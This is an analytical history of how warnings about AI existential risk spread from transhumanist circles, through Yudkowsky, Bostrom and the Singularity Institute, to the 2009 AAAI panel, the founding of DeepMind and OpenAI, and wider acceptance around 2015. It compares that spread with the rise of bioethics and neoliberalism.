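The people who shouted at Omohundro objected to his reasoning, but other researchers seem to have stopped listening before they got to the reasoning, because of the beliefs that came with the warnings. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both transhumanists, and many of their early readers hoped to live for centuries, have their bodies frozen at death or copy their minds into computers. A computer scientist who heard around 2000 that a capable machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous probably heard it from someone who held these hopes, although the argument does not depend on them.

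### What the movement supplied

Transhumanism supplied people who thought the subject was urgent. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes 2002) reports a poll of the Extropians' email list from early that year. On average, respondents expected the next event that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017, and only 21 per cent expected no such event. Someone who thought the world would be transformed within fifteen years had a reason to start work at once, even if no university would pay for it, unlike someone who expected intelligent machines in 2100 or never.

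James Hughes, a transhumanist who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, thought such beliefs made people passive. He wrote that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. Yudkowsky answered on the Extropians' list, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" Hughes was probably right about most Extropians, who in his account discussed catastrophes only occasionally and tended to dismiss them, while Yudkowsky was describing the small minority who had founded an institute.

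The founders of both early institutes came out of the transhumanist movement. Joy, Posner, Leslie and Hibbard also gave warnings in those years, but they came from outside the movement and none of them built an organization to work on AI risk. This comparison is rough because it rests on a handful of cases. Transhumanists also had an existing community to talk to, which may have mattered as much as their beliefs.

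The Singularity Institute's donors were unusual too. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes the institute's appeals from 2002, which presented AI more intelligent than people as a direct way to deal with cancer, AIDS and world hunger, and asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Donors who already expected the Singularity only had to decide whether this was the right group to support, whereas a conventional foundation would have wanted evidence that anyone could build such an AI.

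Working outside universities also gave the advocates time. No philosophy or computer science department would have paid Yudkowsky to spend two years writing blog posts about rationality. Yet according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers in the field say his writing, including the Harry Potter story, helped them decide to join it. The field later built its own training programmes and funders, as well as forums where people can publish results within days. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organization Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world".

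One drawback of this independence was that nobody outside the group was obliged to check its work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Some researchers who study language complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering existing methods.

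In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors described this arrangement more systematically, examining its web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that the same activities recruit members and produce the community's knowledge, so recruitment and knowledge production strengthen each other. A student might join a reading group, find a job through the community's career advice, and then post research on the forum for the next student to read. They called the result an epistemic community, meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. Haas's definition also required recognized expertise, which the early advocates lacked.

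A community of this kind can survive for years without outside approval, as the advocates needed to in 2005. It can also hold a mistaken belief for years. The way members came to a belief does not determine whether it is true, but it does give outsiders a good reason to check.

### What AI researchers heard

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, the panel was meant to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Oren Etzioni and Milind Tambe, who had both written about Asimov's first law, also took part, but nobody from the Singularity Institute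 or the Future of Humanity Institute did.

After months of discussion, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the California conference centre where biologists had drawn up rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) published the findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. One of the panel's three groups had considered the pace of AI and the possible loss of control over it. It started from two popular pictures of the future: Kurzweil's utopia, and the novels and films in which people lose control of robots.

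The panel was sceptical of both pictures. Neither was the one Yudkowsky and Omohundro had drawn, of a machine that does great harm while pursuing a harmless goal. Panellists doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" or a large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, though Horvitz and Selman did not give those reasons. The panellists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and some wanted research to define it better, but the panel treated the worry mainly as one that lay people had picked up from Kurzweil and science fiction.

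This is fairly good evidence that the origins delayed acceptance, and the Singularity Institute was partly responsible because it had invited Kurzweil to speak at its own Summits. Other people associated with the movement made matters worse. Moravec, the main speaker at the Extropians' first conference in 1994, said that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and seemed untroubled by the prospect. In 2001 the Extropians announced a political group to defend new technology, and a report of the event listed Bill Joy and Greenpeace among the "neo-Luddites" the group would oppose. A researcher who was worried about AI would have had little reason to look for allies among the Extropians.

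The panel also had a reason for doubt unrelated to transhumanists. In 1975 biologists had just learned to modify genes and had paused some of their experiments, whereas AI researchers in 2009 called their own progress "somewhat disappointing". The panel's 25 members might well have come to the same conclusion about an intelligence explosion even if they had never heard of Kurzweil.

They took nearer dangers more seriously. They imagined malicious software that would learn about people and organizations over a long period and then secretly do them costly harm, and they recommended starting research on defences before any criminal tried it.

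Kurzweil's publicity may also have prompted the panel. Horvitz and Selman mention his book and a forthcoming film of it, and write that some members thought the panel's study took place amid a sense of urgency among non-experts. In 2014 Horvitz launched a study of AI's effects that is meant to run for a century, and in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) he traces its roots to the panel. So talk of the Singularity probably helped get the long-term future of AI onto a professional society's agenda, even though the society's first response was to reassure people.

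In 2012 the panel's report, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012), appeared again in a book about the Singularity. According to a comment printed with it, the Singularity differs from climate change because it is only partly about avoiding disaster. More and more people would join in, according to the comment, "mostly for happy reasons", and nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" for help. Anyone who used the word "Singularity" to raise money for safety research had to explain that they expected something much worse.

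### Philosophers, and the institute's change of name

Most philosophers ignored superintelligence, though they should have been easier to interest in it than computer scientists. Philosophers often discuss hypothetical cases, such as brains in vats and creatures that behave like people without being conscious, so the fact that no superintelligent machine existed was no reason for them to ignore the subject.

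In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers noted that discussion of the singularity had taken place mostly outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops the Singularity Institute had organized. He considered the academic resistance to the idea a shame and suggested that its speculative flavour might have caused it. He then broke I. J. Good's argument into steps that a philosopher could dispute one at a time.

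In 2012, two years after publishing Chalmers's paper, the journal printed more than twenty commentaries on it. Chalmers was already famous for his work on consciousness and had stated the argument more clearly than most of its supporters, and both probably helped. AI had not changed enough in those two years to explain the interest. Chalmers also used "Singularity" in his title, so the word did not put philosophers off when someone they respected used it.

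The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in January 2013. It said it had agreed to the change when it sold the Summit to Singularity University, so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. The sale was not the only reason, because Muehlhauser had asked *Less Wrong* readers to suggest other names in June 2012, half a year earlier. The institute was already trying to look more respectable after Karnofsky's critique, and it wanted to attract mathematicians, to whom "machine intelligence research" would have sounded more like professional work.

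Gleiberman thinks people replaced "the Singularity" with "intelligence explosion" and "artificial general intelligence" to distance themselves from the fringe rhetoric of the early singularitarians. This may be true of some writers, but "intelligence explosion" is the older term, since Good used it in 1965, and it has a narrower meaning. The Singularity Institute also used it to describe its own mission in a paper written before the institute changed its name. A later copy of the paper has the new name on the cover and the old one in the abstract.

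It is hard to tell what the new name achieved. Interest in the subject rose over the next two years, but Bostrom's book came out in the same period and AI improved quickly. FHI never had "Singularity" in its name and found it easier to reach academics, but it also had the advantage of Oxford's name.

### Was the turn to safety a disguise?

In an April 2023 working paper, Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, calls effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She argues that in the late 1990s transhumanists came to see their libertarian politics and open enthusiasm for technology as a liability, and recast their aims in humanitarian terms, first by promising to save lives and then by warning about existential risks. In her view, their aims, including superintelligence, human enhancement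 and space settlement, stayed the same.

She relies on an idea she calls inoculation, in which a project's promoters protect it from criticism by admitting its dangers first. People who say AI might kill everyone also imply that it will be enormously powerful and is coming soon, and they present themselves as the people to make it safe. Critics then find it harder to ask whether anybody should build it.

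Her main evidence of a deliberate strategy is Hughes's 2002 paper, which she calls an important strategy document. Hughes did offer strategic advice in an abstract that Yudkowsky quoted at the time, writing that by using government to address equity, safety and efficacy, transhumanists could "attract a larger, broader audience". Gleiberman says that transhumanists rapidly adopted this emphasis on safety, and that Yudkowsky's quest for Friendly AI gave way to "AI-safety". The dates do not fit this account. In 1999 Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association published the first draft of its declaration, which already warned that a disaster involving advanced technology could wipe out intelligent life. Hughes did not present the first version of his paper until November 2001, at a conference of scholars who study science. By then Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI*, and Bostrom had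 shown his paper on existential risks to Foresight's supporters. Both men were therefore writing about safety before Hughes recommended it, and "Friendly AI" did not give way to "AI safety" until well over a decade after his paper.

The advocates did not take Hughes's advice either. He wanted governments to make new technologies safe and distribute them fairly, while the Singularity Institute thought regulation would do harm. When Hughes announced his paper on the Extropians' list, signing as a member of the World Transhumanist Association's executive committee, Yudkowsky attacked it. He objected to the phrase "millennial apocalyptic" and wrote that critics had to answer the technical arguments for the Singularity before attributing belief in it to religious fervour. He pointed out that people had wished to fly long before the Wright brothers did, so an old wish is no proof that a new machine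 will fail. He also claimed to have had the most worried view in an earlier debate on the list about self-copying nanomachines.

Hughes softened his position somewhat. In the version that Yudkowsky quoted in January 2002, the idea of the Singularity came from a "transcultural millenarian impulse". By March, Hughes was writing that, among millenarian movements, this one was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument", though he still called it a "techno-Rapture". The fact that two transhumanists were arguing in public over whether the Singularity was a religion suggests that they were not carrying out a common plan.

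Gleiberman has a stronger case about Bostrom. Bostrom organized the World Transhumanist Association in 1997, and according to Hughes it worked towards recognition of transhumanism as an academic discipline. Respectability was therefore a stated aim, but the association pursued it openly under the name of transhumanism. Bostrom was also open about his hopes for AI, telling the *Washington Post* in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence. In 2018 Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, published a similar view on the institute's website. These statements support Gleiberman's claim that the goals had lasted, but they count against her claim that anyone concealed them.

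Her idea of inoculation is hard to test, because a warning counts as promotion and silence would count as naive optimism. The advocates' actions are better evidence. Yudkowsky asked governments to stop AI development a month before her paper appeared, and MIRI later made this its main aim, which we would not expect if the warnings had been a way to promote AI. Her account fits Bostrom better, since he has not gone nearly as far.

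Gleiberman's stronger argument is about effects and does not depend on donors having a hidden motive. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 to reduce the risks of AI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT later set off a race to build larger models. Donors who sincerely feared superintelligence may have brought it closer, and their sincerity would not excuse that.

There is also little sign that the attempt to become respectable persuaded critics at the time. *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), a blog post from the same month as the Asilomar meeting, responds to Hughes's defense of a progressive version of transhumanism. Hughes was by then calling this "technoprogressivism" and linking it to support for a basic income, but the blogger called it "a presumably more progressive Robot Cult".

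### Two histories and a hostile review

Taillandier explains the change in emphasis without assuming that anyone disguised their views. She finds three ideas of the posthuman future in American sources from the 1960s onward, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. In the first, history is driven by free individuals who remake themselves with technology; in the second, by the market; and in the third, by the rational adding up of people's interests over the long term. She places all three within attempts to rethink liberalism after the Second World War. Bostrom's arithmetic about future lives clearly resembles the scalar idea. On this reading, the writers on existential risk belonged to one strand of a divided movement, and that strand became more prominent than the others. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, an essay on the same material, likewise treats the preservation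 of civilization as one transhumanist vision among several.

*Cosmos-Politanism*, Taillandier's later work with Duncan Bell, starts further back, with two British socialists of the 1920s, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who wanted science to remake human biology and eventually send posthumans into space. In the 1950s Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, popularized the word "transhumanism". All three were eminent scientists, and their ideas did not stop them from getting a hearing. The stigma that Yudkowsky met around 2000 therefore probably came less from the ideas than from the people who held them at the time. They were mostly young men on an email list, and Hughes reported that their group had a reputation as an "elitist, kooky cult".

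Critics have continued to treat all these beliefs as a package. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) groups talk of superintelligence with science fiction, religion and "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". He also argues that there is no reason to expect a program with a fixed goal to make domination its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom and Omohundro had argued only that such a program might seek power as a means to some other goal. Grba's objection to the package seems to have interfered with his reading of their argument.

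Adam Becker, a science journalist with a background in physics, attacks this set of ideas at greater length in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He considers superintelligence and cities on Mars fantasies that serve technology billionaires, and he thinks humanity's greatest problems are social ones that more technology will not solve. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković 2026) is a very angry review of the book. Ćirković is an interested party, since he edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom. Much of the review consists of insults, but it also contains two serious arguments.

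Ćirković argues that Becker contradicts himself by calling superintelligence impossible and then demanding strict regulation of the companies trying to build it. This argument is weak, because a government can reasonably ban the sale of a medicine that does not work, since selling it still wastes money and hurts people. Ćirković's better argument is that any future, whatever one's politics, requires people to survive, so the study of threats to survival does not belong to transhumanists or billionaires. A reader who accepts this still has to decide whether AI is one of those threats.

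Ćirković disagrees with Yudkowsky, his former contributor. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and calls the belief that advanced AI will exterminate people "unsupported nonsense". He reasons that new forms of life do not usually destroy older ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, and birds survived the spread of mammals. But people have wiped out many species without meaning to, often just by farming the land where those species lived.

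His position is still useful evidence that transhumanism and the warning about AI don't have to go together. A committed transhumanist can reject the warning, and researchers such as Hinton and Bengio, who did not come from the transhumanist movement, now give it.

### Stigma or the lack of capable machines

Both explanations predict that AI researchers would pay little attention in 2005, but they differ about other cases. If the advocates' reputation was the obstacle, respectable people who gave a similar warning at about the same time should have received more attention. If weak machines were the obstacle, they should have fared no better, and interest should have risen once machines improved, even with the same advocates giving the warning.

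Weld and Etzioni are the best test of the first prediction among computer scientists. They had university posts, a technical method and no connection with transhumanism, yet few colleagues answered their 1994 call. This suggests that respectability was not enough, though they warned about careless programs, not superintelligence. Chalmers is the best test among philosophers, and his case supports the prediction, because he got a large response even though the technology had not changed much. The advocates' reputation probably held philosophers back more than it did computer scientists.

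The most direct testimony comes from Bart Selman of Cornell, who chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, he recalls that the warnings had come from outside AI and that researchers had found them too alarmist. He reports that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly, he says, because machine perception was finally starting to work. He notes that as recently as 2005, a famous self-driving car had driven around "blind".

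Selman had no obvious motive to play down the advocates' influence, and he named both obstacles. But he was one person summarizing the mood of a field, and by then Bostrom's book and Russell's support had also made the subject more respectable. One of his slides suggests that this mattered, because it proposes "Friendly AI by design" and credits the idea to Russell, although Yudkowsky had published the term "Friendly AI" 13 years before Russell took up the cause.

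Better evidence could have come from an experiment in 2005 that showed AI researchers the same two pages, with the Singularity Institute's name on half the copies and a well-known university's on the rest, but nobody seems to have run one. Referees' reports on rejected papers would also help, although the institute submitted so few papers to AI journals that there may not be many. Interviews with the other members of the AAAI panel could show whether they remember the same reasons as Selman.

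The stigma persisted after AI systems became capable. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed people who worked on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the feeling to the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger also noted that some established researchers were put off by *Less Wrong*, where technical work on AI appears beside posts about transhumanism. In 2005 such suspicions did the advocates little harm among computer scientists, few of whom would have worked on the problem anyway. They probably did more harm after 2014, when many more researchers were interested in the question but still did not want to be associated with the people who had been asking it.

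## Did the entrepreneurs or changed conditions put AI risk on the agenda?

By 2015 thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, had signed a letter asking for work on a problem that a panel of the field's leaders had played down in 2009. The advocates of AI risk had no part in the better machine perception that Selman credited for the change, but better perception does not by itself tell anyone that a capable machine might be hard to control. There are four hypotheses about how much the advocates contributed:

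- The advocates' work was sufficient. Their talks, papers and meetings would have made AI risk a recognized problem by about 2015 even if AI had hardly improved.
- Their work was necessary but had to wait for conditions. Few researchers would have recognized the problem by 2015 without it, but few listened until the machines improved.
- They shaped only the form that recognition took. Other people would have raised an alarm at about the same time, in different words and through different organizations.
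- They made little difference. Researchers with no link to them would soon have defined the same problem and started the same work.

Advocacy alone was not enough to put AI risk on AI researchers' agenda in the 2000s, because they responded too little to it. Nine years into its work, the Singularity Institute had a mention in the leading textbook, a few eminent speakers at its Summits, and a panel that wanted to reassure the public. The founders persisted before they had an audience. When Hinton's network won the image contest in 2012, Yudkowsky had been working on Friendly AI for twelve years and Bostrom had been publishing on existential risk for ten, so neither had taken up a subject that was already fashionable.

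### The steps from 2012 to 2015

The main outside change was the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Companies quickly recognized its value. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Chinese company Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million to join it. Hinton turned the offer down and organized an auction, which he stopped at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google. The advocates had contributed nothing to the research that made deep learning succeed, and the bidding would surely have gone much the same way if neither of their institutes had existed.

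The table applies three of the tests to the main steps in the uptake of AI risk. The remaining test, persistence, concerns the founders.

| Step | Earlier contact with the advocates | Their terms or arguments | Outside change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge centre, 2012 | Tallinn was a donor to the Singularity Institute; Rees had written the foreword to Bostrom's 2008 collection | "Existential risk" is in the centre's name | None needed; two of the founders met in 2011 |
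| Article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, spring 2014 | Three of the four authors | It names both early institutes | Visible progress in AI, and a Hollywood film |
| Reception of *Superintelligence*, from July 2014 | Bostrom wrote it; many of its readers had no earlier contact | Readers repeated its title and its arguments | Deep learning, and Google's purchase of DeepMind that January |
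| Musk's $10 million, January 2015 | Hassabis in 2012, then Bostrom's book and Tegmark's institute | Musk called AI an "existential threat" | His investment in DeepMind had shown him its progress |

The Cambridge centre is the best evidence that advocacy could work without a technical advance. In the summer of 2011, a year before the image contest, Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, he later wrote in the *New York Times*. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price was impressed that someone who knew the software industry so well was this worried, and he introduced Tallinn to Rees. But Price was a philosopher, Rees an astronomer and Tallinn a programmer turned investor, so the centre's founding shows little about AI researchers.

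Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published their article in the *Huffington Post* in April 2014 and in the *Independent* in May. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that little serious research on the dangers took place outside a few non-profit institutes, naming those in Cambridge and Oxford, MIRI, and Tegmark's new Future of Life Institute. Tegmark had written a paper with Bostrom in 2005, Wilczek had contributed a chapter to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Russell had given the keynote at an FHI conference the previous autumn. Their article therefore passes the tests of contact and vocabulary. It also passes the test of outside change, because the four cited self-driving cars and digital assistants such as Siri as signs of how fast AI was moving. They took as their occasion the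 film *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist's mind continues in a computer.

Hawking warned in 2001 that computers might take over, and almost nothing came of it, though he was just as famous then as in 2014. When he gave his 2014 warning, he had co-authors who knew the subject, institutes to send readers to, and much better machines to point to. All of these could have contributed to the greater response, and his case does not show how much each one mattered.

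Russell is the author most likely to have raised the subject on his own. In the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995, he and Norvig asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. This is evidence that the advocates were dispensable, since a leading researcher had posed the question five years before the Singularity Institute opened. But Russell did not begin to campaign until almost twenty years after the textbook appeared, by which time he had read the advocates' work and spoken at their conference. Deep learning had also arrived by then, so his case cannot separate the advocates' influence from that of changed conditions either.

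*Superintelligence* shows the effect of timing more clearly. Yudkowsky had made much the same case in Bostrom's 2008 collection, which few people outside the subject noticed, but the 2014 book became a bestseller. Bostrom wrote at greater length and answered more objections, which must explain part of the difference, but his readers had also just seen Google pay hundreds of millions of dollars for an AI company with no products. In early August Musk recommended the book on Twitter and suggested that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to Bostrom's ideas, quotes Bill Gates as saying he is "in the camp that is concerned about superintelligence". Gates probably took the word from Bostrom, since few people outside the advocates' circle had used it before.

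Musk had heard the argument two years before the book came out. According to Metz and colleagues, he met Demis Hassabis of DeepMind at a conference that Peter Thiel's investment fund organized, and later showed him around his rocket factory. Musk said over lunch that he wanted to settle Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to monitor the technology.

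Larry Page of Google offers a rough comparison with Musk. Page saw DeepMind's program playing Atari games and wanted to buy the company. In July 2015, by the same account, he told Musk at a party that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. The same progress in AI made Musk more frightened and Page more eager. Musk had already been introduced to the danger, which supports the view that contact mattered, but two men with different temperaments are a very small sample. Thiel was never as worried as Musk, though he had been in contact with the Singularity Institute for far longer.

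### What deep learning did without the advocates

If the advocates made little difference, the new programs should have led people with no link to them to worry about losing control of AI. Many such people did start to worry about AI, but mostly about other things. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a separate AI ethics movement that drew on older work in engineering, computing and machine ethics. Its members were concerned about biased decisions, autonomous weapons, lost jobs and systems nobody could explain. Governments took up these concerns readily, and most national AI strategies came to include a long section on ethics.

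The ethics movement is the closest thing to a control group in this history, because it responded to much the same advances in AI without depending on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. It put several problems on the agenda, but the danger that a highly capable machine might pursue the wrong goal was not prominent among them. Concern about that danger spread mainly through people who had read the advocates' work or met them. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the advocates made little difference, at least up to 2015. The comparison is imperfect because some members of the ethics movement knew the argument about superintelligence and rejected it. They may also have avoided the subject partly because the advocates were already working on it.

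Tracing vocabulary gives a similar but weaker result. Campos and Schiff count "agents", "corrigibility" and "alignment" among the concepts that MIRI and FHI emphasized and that researchers still use. "Corrigibility" is by far the best evidence of their influence, because it had no technical meaning in AI before MIRI's researchers gave it one. Economists and computer scientists had used "agent" for decades. Russell and MIRI took up "alignment" within weeks of each other, so its current use might derive from either.

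Changed conditions had an effect later on, when chatbots changed Geoffrey Hinton's mind about how soon machines might become more intelligent than people. He told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought this was thirty to fifty years away, or even longer, and that he no longer thought so. If he and a few others of his standing would have spoken out in 2023 even without the advocates, then the advocates brought recognition forward by about eight years and had some people and proposals ready. But Hinton had signed the 2015 letter and had known the arguments for years. By 2023 probably every leading AI researcher had heard them, so nobody can observe how one who hadn't would have reacted to ChatGPT.

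### How the advocates helped to build the machines

The AI advance of 2012 can fairly be treated as a separate cause from the advocates' work. Later progress was less independent of them, because they helped two of the leading laboratories get started.

DeepMind came first, in 2010, when very few investors would listen to its founders' plan to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). One of the founders, Shane Legg, already moved in the advocates' circle. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" that Legg gave to about 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London in October 2009. Yudkowsky knew Thiel, and The New Atlantis reported on a panel at the 2009 Singularity Summit where the two discussed saving the world.

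Metz and colleagues say that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis, once the second-best chess player of his age in the world, went to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco and used a chessboard there to start a conversation. Thiel and his firm then invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time) in DeepMind, becoming its first major investors. Campos and Schiff tell the same story but cite an earlier book by Metz, so their chapter does not confirm it independently. But Metz's team interviewed Hassabis, who was there, and there seems little reason to doubt the introduction.

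It is less certain that DeepMind needed Yudkowsky's help. Hassabis said he had prepared for the meeting for a year, and someone that determined might have found another way to reach Thiel. The timing still suggests that the help was valuable, since an introduction to an unconventional investor mattered most before deep learning succeeded, when there were hardly any others. According to *Book review*, a *Less Wrong* post about a history of DeepMind, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because it went against prevailing opinion, but by late 2012 he declined to invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.

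Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, according to a correction he seems to have posted himself under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Metz and colleagues report that Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, so the stake was worth about $6.5 million, roughly five times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2012. Progress in AI was therefore also making one of the advocates' main donors richer.

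DeepMind's founders believed that their understanding of the dangers made them the right people to build the technology. One of them, Mustafa Suleyman, saw no contradiction in this, since they aimed to reduce the harms without giving up the benefits. Their worry affected the company's sale to Google. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use or to let an independent board oversee its general AI. Google accepted both conditions. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, a result most researchers had thought was still ten years away. Anyone who became concerned about AI after watching that match was responding to a changed condition that the Singularity Institute's founder had helped, in a small way, to bring about.

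### The fears behind OpenAI

OpenAI's founders left better evidence of what they were thinking, because Musk later sued the others and the court made their emails public. Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, an investment programme for new companies, had set out his fears before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His reasons were close to Bostrom's, and he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) dates the post, and a companion piece on regulation, to February 2015.

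Three months later, in a 25 May email reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI that a non-profit would own on behalf of the world. In June he sent Musk a five-part plan for a laboratory where safety would be "a first-class requirement". The Verge found the plan among the trial exhibits. Musk, Altman and others launched OpenAI that December. They recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who had built the 2012 network with Hinton, as research director.

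Musk gave a simpler explanation at the trial in 2026, saying that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", someone who prefers humans to digital forms of life (Fortune 2026). That remark ended their argument at the party. If Metz and colleagues are right that the party took place in July 2015, the quarrel cannot have started the project, because Altman had proposed it in May and planned it in June. The quarrel may have made Musk more willing to pay for it.

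In their emails, OpenAI's founders worried a good deal about who would control a powerful AI, a somewhat different fear from the one Bostrom had described. Sutskever wrote to Musk in September 2017 that the company's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create, and that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk become the dictator. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) had objected within days of the launch that people who worried about an evil owner were assuming somebody could control a superintelligence, when Bostrom's point was that perhaps nobody could. Altman had followed Bostrom closely in February 2015, but by the summer he and Musk had turned the argument into a reason to compete with Google.

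Critics question the founders' fear of AI. In an interview with Big Think, the journalist Karen Hao grants that the founders were concerned for civilization but says that they also wanted to beat their competitors, and that the mission then served as marketing. The judge made a similar remark about Musk, who had since started his own AI company despite the risks he described (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The trial did not settle anyone's motives, since the jury found against Musk because he had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Still, Altman wrote his February post before there was a company to market, so fear of AI was at least one reason for founding it.

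In February 2023 Altman also named a person, writing on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (reprinted in Smoking Robot 2023). Altman was needling a man who had been attacking his company, and he probably exaggerated. Yudkowsky did not take it as a compliment, since he thinks OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances. But the post agrees with what Altman wrote in 2015, except that he credited Bostrom then.

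ChatGPT arguably opened the policy window of 2023, but the advocates had supplied some of OpenAI's motive and, through DeepMind, some of the rivalry that drove the company. Some of them had therefore helped to make the wave, mostly against their wishes, unlike Kingdon's surfers, who only wait for it. Capable chatbots would probably have arrived without them, perhaps some years later, though nobody knows how many. Google's researchers published the network design behind ChatGPT in 2017, and companies with no interest in the advocates had strong commercial reasons to use it.

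### Bioethics and neoliberalism

Older fields show how a prepared group can benefit from a crisis it did not cause. In his study of how young fields grow, Muehlhauser distinguishes internal growth, through deliberate movement-building, from external growth, for example through a change in geopolitics. He found that the mix varies hugely between fields. Bioethics and neoliberalism both had a good deal of each.

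American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. In the 1960s new treatments such as heart transplants raised questions that most doctors considered a distraction from medicine. Theologians and philosophers began to work on these questions full-time, and in 1969 some opened the Hastings Center in New York with money from the Rockefeller family and others. Three years later newspapers revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. When commissions and courts needed experts on ethics, bioethicists were available. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Muehlhauser estimates that donors achieved this with $10 million to $20 million, though he adds that they were lucky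 and that his account may be substantially wrong.

The rise of bioethicists in the United States depended on more than scandals and new technology. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker, who points out that Europe had the same disruptive technology but that bioethicists there remained second-rank authorities. European medical societies had kept control of medical ethics, while the American Medical Association had spent seventy years leaving it to each doctor's conscience. The crisis and the group that had prepared for it both mattered, but bioethicists gained authority only where the medical profession had left the subject alone.

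AI researchers had also neglected the risks of their own field, and no professional society built a research programme on the loss of control in the years after the 2009 panel. When newspapers, donors and some AI researchers began asking about the danger in 2014, the people with books, papers and open problems to offer were at Oxford and MIRI. If the panel had started a serious research programme in 2009, the advocates might have ended up like Europe's bioethicists.

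Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, took longer. In 1938, 26 scholars met to discuss how to update economic liberalism, and in 1947 Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society to continue the work. He advised his allies to cultivate academics, journalists and think tanks for the long term and leave immediate politics alone. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which the dominant Keynesian economists had trouble explaining, and the postwar system of exchange rates collapsed. Hayek's circle caused neither event, but it had a developed alternative and many trained supporters, and within a few years it had allies in office in Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. Muehlhauser contrasts this with the financial crisis of 2008, which many people blamed on neoliberalism. No rival was ready to replace it, so it remained influential.

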